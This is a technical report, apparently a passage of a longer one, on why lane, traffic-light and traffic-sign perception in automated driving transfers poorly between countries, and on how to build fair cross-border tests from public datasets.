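Scoring detection, classification and interpretation separately shows where errors occur. A hypothetical system might find 95% of the lines abroad, identify the type of 90% of those correctly, and apply the right rule to 80% of the correctly identified lines. It would interpret 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 68%, of all lines correctly. A paper that reported only the 95% detection score would make the system look almost ready for use abroad.

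Training on more images of foreign roads can help a model find lines and name their types, but the model can't learn what a white broken centre line means if the labels don't include the direction of traffic beyond it. A national table of rules, like the one for signs, could supply the meaning, but looking it up would also require the line's position on the road, because a solid white line means different things in the centre and at the edge.

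### What happens when the country changes

Researchers often test lane detectors on roads from two countries, but they usually train a separate model for each dataset. All twelve camera-based detectors that Zhao and colleagues list as working in the 2D image were evaluated on both TuSimple, from American highways, and CULane, from Beijing. Good results on both show that a method can learn either country's roads, but not that a model trained in one country would work in the other.

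Some work on domain adaptation, which fits a model to new data with few or no new labels, does train on one of these datasets and test on the other. The drop in score is hard to attribute to the country, because so much else changes:

| | TuSimple | CULane |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Highways | City streets, rural roads and highways |
| Conditions | Mostly daytime and good weather | Includes night, glare and heavy traffic |
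| Image size | 1280 × 720 pixels | 1640 × 590 pixels |
| Hidden or worn lines | Less common | Annotators often marked them from context |
| Usual score | Share of points close to the labelled line | F1, which combines missed and false lines |

A model trained on TuSimple could do badly on CULane because its training data contains no traffic jams at night. Comparing it on CULane with a second model trained on CULane would control for the harder test, but the two training sets would still differ in much more than their road markings.

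TuSimple and CULane also don't capture the most worrying colour difference, between yellow and white centre lines, because China, like the US, uses yellow to divide opposing traffic. Even perfect transfer from TuSimple to CULane would be weak evidence of how the model would treat a white centre line in Germany, especially as neither dataset's evaluation includes line type.

A better-controlled experiment would change only the markings. Researchers could render the same road twice in a simulator, with American lines and then with German ones, keeping the camera, light and traffic identical. They could then change colour, stroke length and width one at a time, scoring position and type separately, which would show which feature caused the drop. Simulated paint is cleaner than real paint, so the results would need checking on real roads.

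In May 2023, Australia asked a UNECE working group to add Australian markings to Regulation No 130. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2023) reports that Australia did so because studies had found that lane departure warning in heavy vehicles already in use was not always as effective there as expected. Unfamiliar markings could explain this, but so could worn paint, bright sun or different road surfaces.

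Warning systems have to handle a wide variety of lane markings. The regulation lists markings for 17 countries, including Japan and Canada but not the United States or Australia, and many of these countries have more than one pattern. Britain, for example, has separate entries for motorways, dual carriageways and faster single carriageways. The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 99/01* (2024) now lets manufacturers run most of the warning tests on either Australian markings or those of a listed country. A test on German markings could therefore count towards approval in Australia, although one part of the rule can still require local markings. In either case, the test markings must be in good condition, although many on real roads are not.

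Zhao and colleagues still list generalising to regions with different painting conventions as an open problem in lane detection. Detecting a line probably transfers better between regions than interpreting what it means, because a bright strip on a darker road looks much the same everywhere. If a colour has a different meaning in a new region, the system can be wrong about every line of that type.

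### What the MUTCD asks road agencies to do

Instead of adapting the model to the road, governments can make the road easier to read. The MUTCD's 2023 edition has a new Part 5 on automated vehicles, and California adopted it with local changes in January 2026. Caltrans' *Traffic Control Device Considerations for Automated Vehicles* (2026), published by the state's transport department, sets out seven measures for markings that agencies should consider:

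- lane and centre lines at least 6 inches wide
- edge lines at least 6 inches wide
- dotted extensions of the edge line past ramps and where new lanes begin
- chevrons in the wedge between an exit and the main road, so that it doesn't look like a lane
- raised markers only in addition to paint, never in place of it
- dark contrast markings on pale road surfaces
- broken lines with uniform strokes and gaps

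Several of these recommendations address errors that result from how detectors work. The filter in the Brazilian system measures how much brighter a line is than its surroundings, so pale concrete weakens the signal and a black border restores it. The advice on raised markers matters in California, where rows of small ceramic domes long served as lane lines on many freeways. A model trained to detect painted strips could easily miss them.

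Part 5 also covers roadworks. Caltrans advises agencies to remove old markings as soon as they can, and to use continuous lines where a work zone begins or lanes shift, because half-removed paint and scars on the surface can lead a vehicle into the wrong position. Germany instead leaves the old markings visible and adds yellow lines that override them. A US-trained system would need to learn that rule before it could drive through German roadworks.

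Part 5 recommends that agencies make clear which lane or road each sign applies to, avoid clutter, and consider the refresh rate of LED displays, which can make them flicker on camera. It also allows machine-readable codes on signs if people can't see the codes.

None of the seven measures for markings is compulsory. Agencies only "should consider" them, and the MUTCD still accepts 4-inch lines. On a mile of two-lane road with two solid edge lines and a broken centre line, going from 4 to 6 inches raises the painted area from 3,960 to 5,940 square feet. Each repainting therefore takes 50% more material, although labour and traffic control costs need not rise as much. Wider lines also help human drivers, which strengthens the case for paying for them. FHWA notes that widening edge lines from 4 to 6 inches has improved safety at places where cars had a history of running off the road.

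A bigger limitation is that the marking rules don't cover every road. FHWA requires centre lines on paved two-way roads with three or more lanes, and on main urban roads that are at least 20 feet wide and carry 6,000 or more vehicles a day. It recommends them on somewhat quieter main roads, but many local streets don't need any. Agencies may also exempt roads with fewer than 6,000 vehicles a day from the minimum standard for how brightly markings reflect headlights. An automated car that leaves the main roads will therefore encounter faint lines or none.

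Better paint solves only part of the problem for a system trained in another country. A wide, clean yellow line is easier to detect, but a system trained in Germany, where yellow lines are temporary, still has to treat it as permanent in the US.

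## Traffic lights before or beyond the junction

Red, amber and green mean nearly the same thing everywhere, so colour causes less trouble with traffic lights than with road markings. The position of the lights varies more. Near-side signals stand at or close to the stop line, almost next to the first driver in the queue, while far-side signals stand beyond the junction, where drivers see them across the side street. A model trained on one arrangement may look for the light in the wrong place in a country that uses the other.

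### The rules on position

In the United States, each approach with through traffic needs at least two main signal heads. According to Caltrans' *Design Features of Traffic Control Signals* (2026), California's version of the MUTCD chapter, at least one of the two, and preferably both, must be:

- at least 40 feet (12 m) beyond the stop line
- no more than 180 feet (55 m) beyond it, unless the agency adds a near-side head
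- within about 20 degrees either side of the centre of the approach, measured from a point 10 feet behind the line

Agencies may depart from the distances where the width of the crossing road makes them impractical. The distances are national, since Roundabout Tech's *Design Features of Traffic Control Signals*, an unofficial copy of the eleventh edition without California's changes, gives the same ones. FHWA's *Lateral and Longitudinal Location of Primary Signal Faces* (2009) shows that they are unchanged from the previous edition. If both main heads are on posts, both must be on the far side, one to the left of the approach lanes and one to the right.

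The original 1968 text of the Vienna Convention has no rule on where signals go at a junction. A later amendment, reproduced in Estonia's official gazette, Riigi Teataja, requires signals to stand before the junction or hang above its middle, and allows countries to repeat them on the far side or at the driver's eye level. An American junction with signals only on the far side would break this rule.

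The table shows the usual arrangements in five countries, though individual junctions vary.

| | Main signal | Other heads | Order of lamps | From red to green | Usual lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Far side | A second main head, usually also far side | Vertical, or horizontal with red on the left | Directly | 300 mm |
| Germany | Near side | Often one overhead or on the left, also near side | Vertical | Through red and amber together | 200 mm, sometimes 300 mm |
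| France | Near side | Small repeater at eye level on the same post | Vertical | Directly | 200 mm, sometimes 300 mm |
| United Kingdom | Near side | A second signal, usually beyond the junction | Vertical | Through red and amber together | 200 mm, sometimes 300 mm |
| Japan | Far side | Near-side head at some large junctions | Mostly horizontal, with red on the right | Directly | 250 or 300 mm |

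Caltrans notes that hanging the main signal heads over the far side of the junction reduces red-light running and late entries on yellow, compared with mounting them on roadside posts. The safety argument for near-side lights is that drivers who roll past the stop line lose sight of the signal, which encourages them to stop at the line and keeps the pedestrian crossing clear.

### What a waiting car can see

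The same effect is a problem for a fixed camera. Suppose a car has stopped with its camera 2 m behind the line. If the signal is d metres beyond the line and s metres to the side, and the camera is b metres behind the line, the signal's angle from straight ahead is:

θ = arctan(s / (b + d))

Seen from 2 m behind the stop line, a near-side head 1 m beyond the line and 3 m to the side is arctan(3/3), or 45 degrees, from straight ahead. A far-side head 25 m beyond the line and also 3 m to the side is at arctan(3/27), or about 6 degrees. A camera with a 60-degree view covers 30 degrees on each side, so it captures the far-side head but not the near-side one.

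To keep the near-side head in view, the camera would have to be at least 5.2 m from it along the road, which is 4.2 m behind the line. A car whose camera is 2 m behind its front bumper would have to stop 2.2 m short of the line at every red light. That's possible, but a developer who had worked only with American junctions would have had no reason to program it.

Hanging the near-side head over the lane doesn't help. If the lamp is 5.5 m above the road and the camera 1.4 m, the lamp is 54 degrees above the horizontal from 3 m away, well outside the camera's view, but only 9 degrees above it from 27 m. American rules require similar heights for overhead signals, with the bottom of the housing at least 15 feet (4.6 m) above the road and the top no higher than 25.6 feet (7.8 m).

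France's low repeaters solve the height problem for a driver, who can turn to look at the post, but not for a fixed camera, because the repeater is just as far to the side as the main head. Britain's second signal would help a camera much more, at least where the signal is beyond the junction.

A wider camera could keep near-side lights in view at the stop line, but with the same number of pixels it makes everything in the image smaller. In an image 1,920 pixels wide, a 60-degree view corresponds to a focal length of about 1,660 pixels and a 120-degree view to about 550, so a traffic light near the centre would be a third as wide in the wider view. A car for countries with near-side lights therefore probably needs two cameras, a wide one for waiting at the line and a narrower one for the approach.

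### What an approaching car can see

On the approach, the angle matters less than the size of the lamp in the image. A signal lens of diameter D at distance Z is fD/Z pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a 200 mm signal lens at 60 m is 2,000 × 0.2 / 60, or about 7 pixels wide, the same as a 300 mm one at 90 m.

Larger American lenses thus roughly make up for the extra distance across the junction, so a lens's apparent size is a poor guide to distance in a new country. A system that assumed every lens was 300 mm wide would place a German 200 mm light at 90 m when it was at 60 m. That 30 m error could easily place a light from the near side of a junction on the far side.

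*Traffic Light Recognition using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Pavlitska, Lambing and colleagues, 2023) reports that the layers of Inception-v3, a standard network, cannot guarantee the detection of an object 5 pixels wide, so researchers who used it had to adapt their detector for small lights. The MUTCD recommends that drivers approaching at 30 mph have a continuous view of both main heads from at least 270 feet (82 m) before the stop line. From there, a 300 mm lens 25 m beyond the line is 5.6 pixels wide, and a 200 mm lens at the line is 4.9. The housing around the lamps is larger, which helps the detector find the light but doesn't help it tell an arrow from a plain disc.

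### Choosing the right light

Position also affects signal relevance, the matching of lights to lanes. If a US-trained system is waiting in Germany at a red near-side light that is outside the camera's view, it could match the wrong signal to its lane. For example, it could use the green near-side signal at the next junction, whose stop line is 50 m further on.

The next junction's green light is 51 m beyond the line where the car is waiting and about 3 degrees off the car's axis. That is inside the zone where an American agency would have to put the main signal for the junction where the car is waiting. A system that had learned to rely on that zone could mistake the green light for its own signal and drive through a red light.

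In *TLD-READY*, Polley, Pavlitska and colleagues (2024) mention an earlier system that treats the largest and topmost light as the relevant one. They expect it to perform badly because that light often belongs to another lane. Where the lights stand before the junction, the rule also has trouble once the relevant light has left the camera image, because the largest light remaining probably belongs to another junction.

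Polley and colleagues use the arrows painted on the road instead. Their system detects the arrows, identifies which ones are in the car's own lane, and matches these to the arrows or discs on the traffic lights. It matches a right-turn arrow on the road to a right-turn arrow on a light or, if there is none, to a plain disc. When the car gets so close to the line that the road arrows disappear from view, the system uses the ones it detected earlier.

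On recordings from German cities, the step that picks out the car's own arrows was 96% accurate. When the team moved the system to their own test car in Karlsruhe, also in Germany, its results were no longer good enough to use. This step uses each arrow's position and size in the image, which change with the camera, so the team concluded that it needed retraining on data from the new car.

Matching road arrows to the symbols on traffic lights is a good way to separate lanes, and it doesn't assume that the lights are on a particular side of the junction. But it ignores distance, so if this junction and the next both have plain round lights, the arrows don't help to pick out the nearer ones.

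### Where to stop

A red light's position also determines where drivers have to stop. Under Article 23 of the Convention, they must stop at the stop line or, if there isn't one, before passing the level of the signal. But if the signal is in the middle of the junction or on the opposite side, they must stop before entering the junction or the pedestrian crossing. Drivers may therefore have to stop at different points for two identical red lights, a difference that a label such as "red" doesn't capture.

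If snow or worn paint hides the stop line, a driving system designed for near-side lights might stop 1 m before the signal. At an American junction, where the main signal is 12 to 55 m beyond the line, it would stop 11 to 54 m past the line, probably in the path of crossing traffic.

The opposite mistake is less dangerous. A system that places the stop line at least 12 m before the signal would stop about 11 m short in Germany. It might block a side entrance, or fail to reach the road sensor that detects waiting cars, in which case the light might stay red for a long time.

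A visible stop line prevents both errors if the system gives it priority over the position of the light. Developers should probably test junctions with hidden lines separately, because good results at junctions with freshly painted lines could mask these errors.

### Lamp order and light sequence

Red is always at the top of a vertical head. On a horizontal head, the Convention puts it on the left where traffic drives on the right, and on the right where traffic drives on the left. Japan is not a party to the Convention, but it drives on the left and also puts red on the right. A classifier that had learned "left lamp means red" from horizontal heads in the US would get conflicting evidence from colour and position in Japan. Colour would usually outweigh position, but an overexposed lamp at night can look almost white, and position may then be the best remaining clue.

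Developers often mirror training images to get more variety. Mirroring a horizontal light gives it the other country's lamp order, which could help a model that has to work in both countries. It also turns left arrows into right arrows, so their labels have to be swapped.

In Germany and the UK, red and amber light up together just before green. The Convention requires drivers to keep waiting during this phase. The US has no such phase, and the seven classes of the American LISA dataset include "stop" and "warning" but none for the combination. A US-trained model would have to assign it one of the existing classes. If the model output "warning", the planner might apply the American rule for yellow and let a car that was too close to stop comfortably continue through a light that was still red.

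A classifier trained without examples of Austria's flashing green has a similar gap. A system that stores only one colour per signal head also can't represent a red light with an additional green arrow, which under the Convention allows traffic to go in the arrow's direction. Japan often uses this combination.

### Traffic-light datasets by country

Pavlitska and colleagues compare the main public datasets. The last column of the table adds where the main signal usually stands in each country.

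| Dataset | Country | Images | Resolution | Label classes | Usual position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaRa | France | 11,179 | 640 × 480 | 4 | Near side |
| LISA | United States | 43,007 | 1280 × 960 | 7 | Far side |
| WPI | United States | 3,456 | 1920 × 1080 | 21 | Far side |
| Bosch Small Traffic Lights | United States | 13,427 | 1280 × 720 | 15 in training, 4 in testing | Far side |
| DriveU | Germany | 40,979 | 2048 × 1024 | 620 | Near side |
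| Cityscapes TL++ | Germany | 5,000 | 2048 × 1024 | 6 | Near side |
| S²TLD | China | 5,786 | 1920 × 1080 and 1280 × 720 | 5 | Far side |

All four countries drive on the right, so these datasets contain neither Britain's combination of near-side and far-side signals nor Japan's horizontal signals with red on the right. Researchers have collected images in Japan, Singapore, Malaysia and other countries that drive on the left, but Pavlitska and colleagues list those collections as private.

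The label sets are hard to compare. DriveU has 620 classes because it counts every combination of attributes, including colour, symbol, number of lamps and the direction the head faces. It also records whether a light is relevant to the car, which makes it the most useful of the seven for studying signal relevance. Its labels don't record whether a light is before or beyond the junction. DriveU, LISA and the Bosch set include depth data from stereo cameras, so researchers could work out the distance to many of the lights and label their positions relative to the junction themselves.

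Other problems would affect a comparison between countries. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, notes that LISA's annotators missed some lights, including a red arrow that should have been labelled "stop left". A detector that correctly found this arrow would lose points for a false detection. Sources also disagree about where LISA was recorded. Pavlitska and colleagues name San Francisco, Berkeley and Chicago, while *Traffic Light Recognition Using Deep Learning and Prior Maps for Autonomous Cars* (Possatti, Guidolini and colleagues, 2019) gives San Diego.

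### How much accuracy changes between places

Detectors can lose accuracy even between places in the same country. *VALUE* (2020), a study of automatic labelling, used a detector trained on the Bosch dataset, which comes from the San Francisco Bay Area. The detector found 90% of the lights in the Bosch test images. Without further training, it found 85% in images from San Francisco and New York, and its boxes fitted the lights poorly. The cameras and surroundings differed from those in the Bosch images, but American rules on signal position applied to both sets.

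Polley and colleagues found a much larger drop within Germany. Their detector, trained on DriveU, scored 0.61 on DriveU's test images but only 0.28 on new images from their own car in Karlsruhe. These scores are mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1, combines missed and false detections, and gives every category equal weight.

The team reports that the colours were almost always right, even on the new drives. The detector had more trouble with arrows at long range, and it often reported lights where there were none. The new images also contained two combined arrows, straight-and-left and straight-and-right, that the model had not learned. Because mAP weights all categories equally, even a few rare arrows can lower the score a lot.

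Fine-tuning with 9,000 images from the new car, split between training and validation, raised the score to 0.959 on 600 images from a separate drive in another season. This is encouraging for adapting a detector to a new country, though the test drives were in the same city as the training drives. A new camera and two new arrows can more than halve the score within Germany, so we could learn little about the effect of the country from a similar drop between Germany and the US.

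In the most direct cross-country test, Possatti and colleagues trained YOLOv3, a fast general-purpose object detector, on German images from DriveU and American images from LISA, then tested it in the Brazilian city of Vitória. They classified lights only as green or red, counting yellow as red because yellow examples were scarce. The table shows recall (the share of lights found) and average precision, both in percent.

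| Test images | Country in the training data? | Recall | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (DriveU) | Yes | 91.1 | 85.6 |
| United States (LISA) | Yes | 62.5 | 50.6 |
| Brazil (Vitória) | No | 62.3 | 55.2 |

The difficulty of the test images clearly matters at least as much as whether the detector trained on that country's roads. It did slightly better in Brazil than in the US, where it had trained, so the 30-point gap between Germany and Brazil doesn't measure the loss from crossing a border.

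The German score also benefits from an easier test. Polley and colleagues note that Possatti's team kept only 23,550 of the 39,384 red and green lights in the German test data. The team kept lights that faced the car and had at least three lamps. It also cropped 384 columns of pixels from each side of the German images, where a near-side light appears when the car gets close. The German result is therefore weak evidence about the hardest near-side cases.

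Possatti and colleagues didn't run the same test on a model trained on Brazilian images, so it's impossible to separate the effect of foreign training from the difficulty of the Brazilian images. They also didn't report separate scores for near-side and far-side lights.

*Self-Driving Cars* (2019), a survey, reports that a detector's performance drops to 58.3% when its training data comes from another dataset. The figure seems to come from Jensen, Nasrollahi and Moeslund (2017). Their paper, *Evaluating State-of-the-art Object Detector on Challenging Traffic Light Data*, tested an earlier version of YOLO on LISA, where it scored 90.49% on one daytime sequence. The 58.3% appears to belong to another run, which used exactly the same training configuration as an older detector called ACF. If so, the figure shows how much the choice of training data matters for one American test, and doesn't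 measure the effect of changing country.

None of these experiments isolates signal position, so it is unclear how much of any drop in performance between, say, the US and Germany comes from the different placement of the lights. Recent work seems to focus on other problems. Many of the traffic-light papers that Zhao and colleagues cite in their 2026 survey are about making detectors faster or more robust.

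British roads would be a good place to test how a traffic light's position affects detection. Where the near-side signal and the one beyond the junction show a driver the same colour, a single recording captures both positions with the same camera, weather and traffic. Researchers could compare how often a detector finds each signal at a given distance, then check whether the difference depends on which country's roads the detector was trained on.

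### Using a map to find the light

Possatti and colleagues combined their detector with a map showing the position of every relevant light on the car's route, so the system didn't have to infer from the image which light applied.

To make the map, the researchers drove the route once and ran the detector on the recording. They calculated each light's position in three dimensions from the laser-scanner measurements that fell inside its detected box. A person then removed false detections and lights that governed other lanes.

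When the car comes within 100 m of a mapped light, the system calculates where the light should appear in the camera image. It draws a sphere with a radius of 1.5 m around the light's mapped position and ignores any detection outside it. The detection closest to the mapped position determines the colour. If there is no detection inside the sphere, the system reports the light as "off" and the car slows to a stop.

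The team tested this on five recordings from one avenue, where lights for straight and left-turning traffic were often visible at the same time. With a low threshold for accepting detections, the system first identified the correct colour about 93 m from the light on average, compared with 84 m with a stricter threshold. The low threshold allowed more false detections, but the map filtered out most of them.

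The remaining errors included reporting green for a red light, which is dangerous. In the longest recording, the system did this in 12 of the 1,025 frames in which the relevant light was red. Those 12 frames total less than a second at the camera's 16 frames per second, and they occurred far from the light. A planner could reduce the risk by waiting for several consistent frames before accepting a green.

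With a map, a car depends less on where a country usually puts its traffic lights, because a stored position works equally well before or beyond the junction. But the map has to be accurate, and so does the car's estimate of its own position and direction. If the estimated direction is wrong by 1 degree, a light 100 m away appears 1.7 m from its expected place, outside the 1.5 m sphere. Polley and colleagues note that Apollo, an open-source driving system that also uses maps, needs large search areas because of such errors.

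A larger search area makes the system more likely to pick the wrong light. American guidance recommends at least 8 feet (2.4 m) between an overhead turn signal and the nearest head for another movement, which is enough for a 1.5 m search sphere. When agencies modify existing signals, they may reduce the gap to 3 feet (0.9 m). The neighbouring light then falls inside the sphere, so if the detector misses the right light, the system could accept a green arrow meant for another lane.

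A map also works only on roads that somebody has surveyed, and Polley and colleagues point out that maps rarely include the mounting height of each light. Roadworks can add temporary signals, so the system still needs a way to handle lights that aren't on the map.

At a near-side stop line, a map would let the system work out that its own light is outside the camera's view, and that it should wait rather than obey the green light at the next junction. The map wouldn't show when the car's own light changes, so the car would still need a wider camera or a junction that broadcasts its signals by radio.

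## Building a test that crosses a border

An offline test runs a model on recorded images and compares its predictions with labels, without using the predictions to control a car. Testing sign recognition in a new country requires training images from elsewhere, labelled images from the new country, a list of sign categories that fits both sets, and a scoring method. Published datasets supply most of the images for a first test. Combining them is harder, because the score should reflect the change of country rather than other differences between the datasets.

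Take a developer who wants to know how well a model trained elsewhere would read signs in Slovenia.

### Datasets from a single country

Slovenia has a good public dataset called DFG. Tabernik and Skočaj (2019) describe it in *Deep Learning for Large-Scale Traffic-Sign Detection and Recognition*. They built it from street photographs that a company had taken to inventory road signs. The table compares it with four other widely used sets. The German figures come from Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, in *Man vs. Computer*, the Chinese and Russian ones from Ertler and colleagues, and the American ones from Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*.

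| Dataset | Country | Images of signs | Categories | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | Germany | 51,840 | 43 | Crops, 30 of each physical sign |
| TT100K | China | 26,349 | 221, of which 45 have more than 100 examples | Full scenes |
| DFG | Slovenia | 13,239 | 200 | Full scenes |
| ARTS | United States | 36,187 | 175 | Full scenes |
| RTSD | Russia | 104,358 | 156 | Video frames showing 15,630 physical signs |

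Some of these numbers differ between sources. Zhao and colleagues list 127 categories for TT100K and 106 for RTSD, perhaps because they counted different releases. ARTS comes in three configurations, which the University of Vermont calls Easy, Challenging and Video-Logs. A developer should record which version the test uses and recount its categories.

The category counts also depend on which signs the researchers excluded. Stallkamp and colleagues started with 70 German categories, but dropped signs with fewer than 30 images and then categories with fewer than nine signs, which left 43. Tabernik and Skočaj required at least 20 examples per category. These rules make sense for training, but they remove rare signs, and a sign used in only one country may well be rare. The German and Slovenian sets also contain only daytime images.

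### Datasets from many countries

The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset (MTSD) has 52,453 fully labelled images from around the world, covering 400 sign categories (313 in an earlier version). Ertler and colleagues chose the images country by country, aiming for 20% each from Europe, Asia and North America, 15% each from South America and Oceania, and 10% from Africa. The cameras came from over 200 manufacturers, so a model is less likely to mistake camera differences for country differences than with TT100K, whose images all come from one camera setup. But Africa has only about 5,200 images, too few to test most of its countries separately.

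*TSCLIP* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) combined ten existing datasets, including DFG and MTSD, into a cross-regional set called CRTS. Reducing the labels to 46 common categories left about 191,000 images. None of the ten sources contains all 46 categories. MTSD has 45, ARTS has 27 and the Iranian source has 26. The team therefore trained each model on two sources, to cover all 46, and tested it on the other eight.

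TS-1M, which Zhao, Qi and colleagues published in 2026, is much larger, with 454 categories and 1,267,558 images. About 293,000 of these are augmented images, which the team made by rotating or shifting other images, changing their brightness or colour, or adding blur or noise. That leaves about 975,000 originals. The 22 source datasets that the paper lists add up to about 567,000 images, so more than 400,000 must come from other public sources. These unlisted sources matter later, when the developer has to find and remove every image from one country.

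### Merging the labels

To combine datasets, researchers have to convert each source's labels to a common list. For TS-1M, Zhao and colleagues compared the drawings and meanings of the source categories. They merged categories that meant the same thing but kept differences in number, direction, type of vehicle and function. For example, speed limits of 30 and 40 have separate labels, and so do "no parking" and "no stopping or standing". The team reviewed all 454 categories by hand. Because this review covered categories rather than individual images, an image mislabeled in its original dataset could still be mislabeled in TS-1M.

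Merging sign classes by meaning hides differences in design. MTSD gives clearly different versions of the same message their own classes, while a list like TS-1M's can combine them. For example, a test might have 100 images labelled "bend ahead", 80 showing a triangle and 20 a yellow diamond. A model that got 95% of the triangles and 40% of the diamonds right would score 84% on the category, but it would misread most bend warnings in a country that uses diamonds.

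Merging can also hide errors that matter to the planner, such as the confusions over units and local meanings described earlier. If one label covers both versions of a sign, the test counts either version as correct.

It's safer to keep the original label, the design and the local rule in separate columns for every image, and to merge only when calculating the score. The developer can then score the same predictions both by design and by message.

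### Signs that the common list leaves out

A test limited to shared categories can't measure how a model handles signs that only the new country uses. Suppose that a model is right about 90% of the signs in the shared categories, and that these make up 70% of the signs a car encounters. If it gets none of the other signs right, its accuracy over all encounters is:

0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0 = 0.63, or 63%

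A paper could correctly report 90% accuracy for this model, even though the model would misread more than a third of the signs on the road. Its overall accuracy could not exceed 70% even if it read every sign in the shared categories correctly.

Assuming zero accuracy on unfamiliar signs is right for an ordinary classifier, because it has to pick one of its known labels. A system that can answer "unknown" would do less harm. If it gave that answer for 80% of the unfamiliar signs, it would still label 63% of all signs correctly, but it would mislabel only 13% instead of 37%, and leave the other 24% unidentified. The test should therefore include unfamiliar signs and count "unknown" separately from a wrong label.

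The 70% is invented, but real coverage can be lower. CRTS includes only 4,769 Slovenian images, about 36% of the signs in DFG. The team may have removed some of the missing images during cleaning because they were poor, and a road inventory includes many direction and information signs that hardly affect how a car should drive. In MTSD, annotators drew boxes around 257,541 signs, but only about 88,000 of them have one of the 400 labels. The rest include direction signs, signs too unclear to read and signs outside the list. Ertler and colleagues put these in a general class, "other-sign", which they leave out of the score.

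To find the share for Slovenia, the developer could film several hours of ordinary driving there and count the signs, including those without a label. A separate count of signs that change what the car must do would help, because missing a speed limit matters much more than missing the name of a village.

### Holding out a region

The next step is to make sure that the model hasn't already trained on Slovenian signs. With a dataset as mixed as TS-1M, that takes a regional holdout, a test in which all training images from the target region are removed. The procedure that Zhao and colleagues used would work like this for Slovenia:

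1. Choose DFG as the target and set its test images aside.
2. Remove all other DFG images from the training pool, including those that Tabernik and Skočaj meant for training.
3. Remove Slovenian images that came from any other source, such as MTSD.
4. Remove the augmented copies of all these images.
5. Take a publicly available pretrained model and train it further on the images that remain.
6. Convert the labels of the DFG test images to the TS-1M list and run the test.

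If D is the whole training pool, S the training images from the target dataset and R the training images from its region, the model trains on:

D \ (S ∪ R)

The backslash means "without", and S ∪ R is every image that belongs to S, R or both. The team repeated this for ten targets, training each of the 19 models separately for each target, for a total of 190 runs.

MTSD, one of the ten targets, has no single region to remove, so the team removed all MTSD images but kept images from the same countries in other datasets. The result therefore measures how well a model performs on a new dataset, which may not include any new country.

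### What the holdout still lets in

Removing Slovenia from the training data still leaves images from Germany, Belgium, Poland and other countries that use Vienna Convention designs. A Slovenian speed limit sign looks much like a German one, so a model could do well in Slovenia without being able to handle an unfamiliar sign system. The test is realistic for a developer who has German data and wants to expand to Slovenia, but it greatly understates the difficulty for one who has only American data.

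The test also depends on how the region is defined. If a test on the United States removes only American images from the training pool, similar Canadian signs remain. Zhao and colleagues don't explain how they assigned individual images to regions, and at least one entry in their list of sources looks wrong. It lists the region of a set called "BritishTS" as "British" but cites a collection of signs from British Columbia. A developer who relied on that entry would leave 2,217 Canadian images in the training data for a test on Canada.

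The holdout doesn't remove images from a model's pretraining data either. CLIP, for example, learned from a huge collection of captioned web images before any training on TS-1M, and that collection probably included street scenes from many countries. A holdout can therefore test how CLIP performs without labelled training images from the target country, but not how it would perform if its pretraining had also included none of that country's signs.

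A stricter test would use several training runs, removing only Slovenia in one, Slovenia and its neighbours in another, and every country with Convention designs in a third. If accuracy fell sharply between runs, much of it had depended on images from similar countries. Each run should use the same number of training images, because otherwise accuracy could fall simply from having less data. The developer can match the numbers by randomly removing images from the larger training sets.

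### Duplicates and repeated signs

Merged datasets can contain the same photograph more than once. People often copy images from older collections and upload them to public platforms under a new name, so removing images by source may not remove every copy. A developer should search for near-identical images across the training and test sets and inspect the closest matches by eye.

Different photographs of the same physical sign are a more common problem. GTSRB has 30 images of each sign, taken as the car approached it. Stallkamp and colleagues put all 30 in the same part of the dataset so that the training and test images would be independent. Tabernik and Skočaj grouped photographs taken within 50 metres of each other and put each whole group in either the training set or the test set.

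The ordinary TS-1M split keeps each image with its augmented copies but doesn't keep all photographs of one sign together. A model could therefore train on some photographs of a German sign and be tested on others. The holdout runs avoid this problem because they exclude the whole target dataset from training. But the overlap can inflate the score on the ordinary split, and comparing that score with a holdout score would then exaggerate the loss from crossing a border.

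Repeated signs also make a test set seem larger than it is. The 12,630 test images in GTSRB show only 421 physical signs. If all the images were independent, a score of 95% would have a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. If the model got the 30 images of each sign either all right or all wrong, the margin would be about 2.1 points. The actual margin is somewhere in between, so a difference of half a point between two models on this test may be due to chance.

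### Cropped signs and full scenes

GTSRB and TS-1M consist of cropped images with one sign in each, so they test classification but not detection. As with lane markings, the success rates at each step multiply. A system that finds 85% of the signs in a new country and names 90% of those correctly reads about 77% of all the signs, but a test on cropped images would give it a score of 90%.

Crops also leave out everything that isn't a sign. On a real street, a detector may mistake an advertisement or a sticker on a lorry for a sign, and the system may then read a speed limit where there is none. To count these false alarms, the developer needs full scenes, including some without any signs. DFG has full scenes, but each one contains at least one sign. For Germany, *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark*, from the Institut für Neuroinformatik, provides 900 images, each with zero to six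 signs.

Crop quality also matters. People drew the boxes in most datasets, and a detector's boxes are less accurate, especially around unfamiliar shapes. Running the classifier on both kinds of crop would show how much the detector's boxes reduce its accuracy.

Datasets also differ in the smallest sign they count. Tabernik and Skočaj ignore signs under 30 pixels in DFG, while the MTSD annotators marked signs whose shorter side was over 10 pixels. For a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a sign 60 centimetres wide covers 30 pixels at 40 metres and 10 pixels at 120 metres. A car at 50 km/h reaches a sign 40 metres away in 2.9 seconds. A good score on DFG therefore shows that a system can read signs at fairly close range, which may be too late for a comfortable stop.

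### Overall and per-category accuracy

Top-1 accuracy counts every image equally, so the most common signs dominate it. Suppose a test has 910 images of one common sign and 10 images each of nine rare ones. A model that gets 900 of the common images and half of the rare ones right scores 94.5% overall. Its macro-recall, the average of its accuracy in the ten categories, is only 55%. Macro-recall is much more sensitive to rare signs.

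Macro-recall can be unstable, though. The smallest categories in DFG have only five test images each, so one mistake changes a category's score by 20 percentage points. A developer should publish the number of physical signs in each category next to its score and avoid drawing conclusions from the smallest categories.

Neither number estimates accuracy on the road, because researchers choose images to make useful datasets, not to match what drivers encounter. The developer can estimate road accuracy by multiplying the accuracy in each category by that category's share of the signs counted on local drives, then adding the results. The developer should still report the most dangerous confusions separately, because mistaking "no entry" for "no parking" once in a thousand signs would barely change any average.

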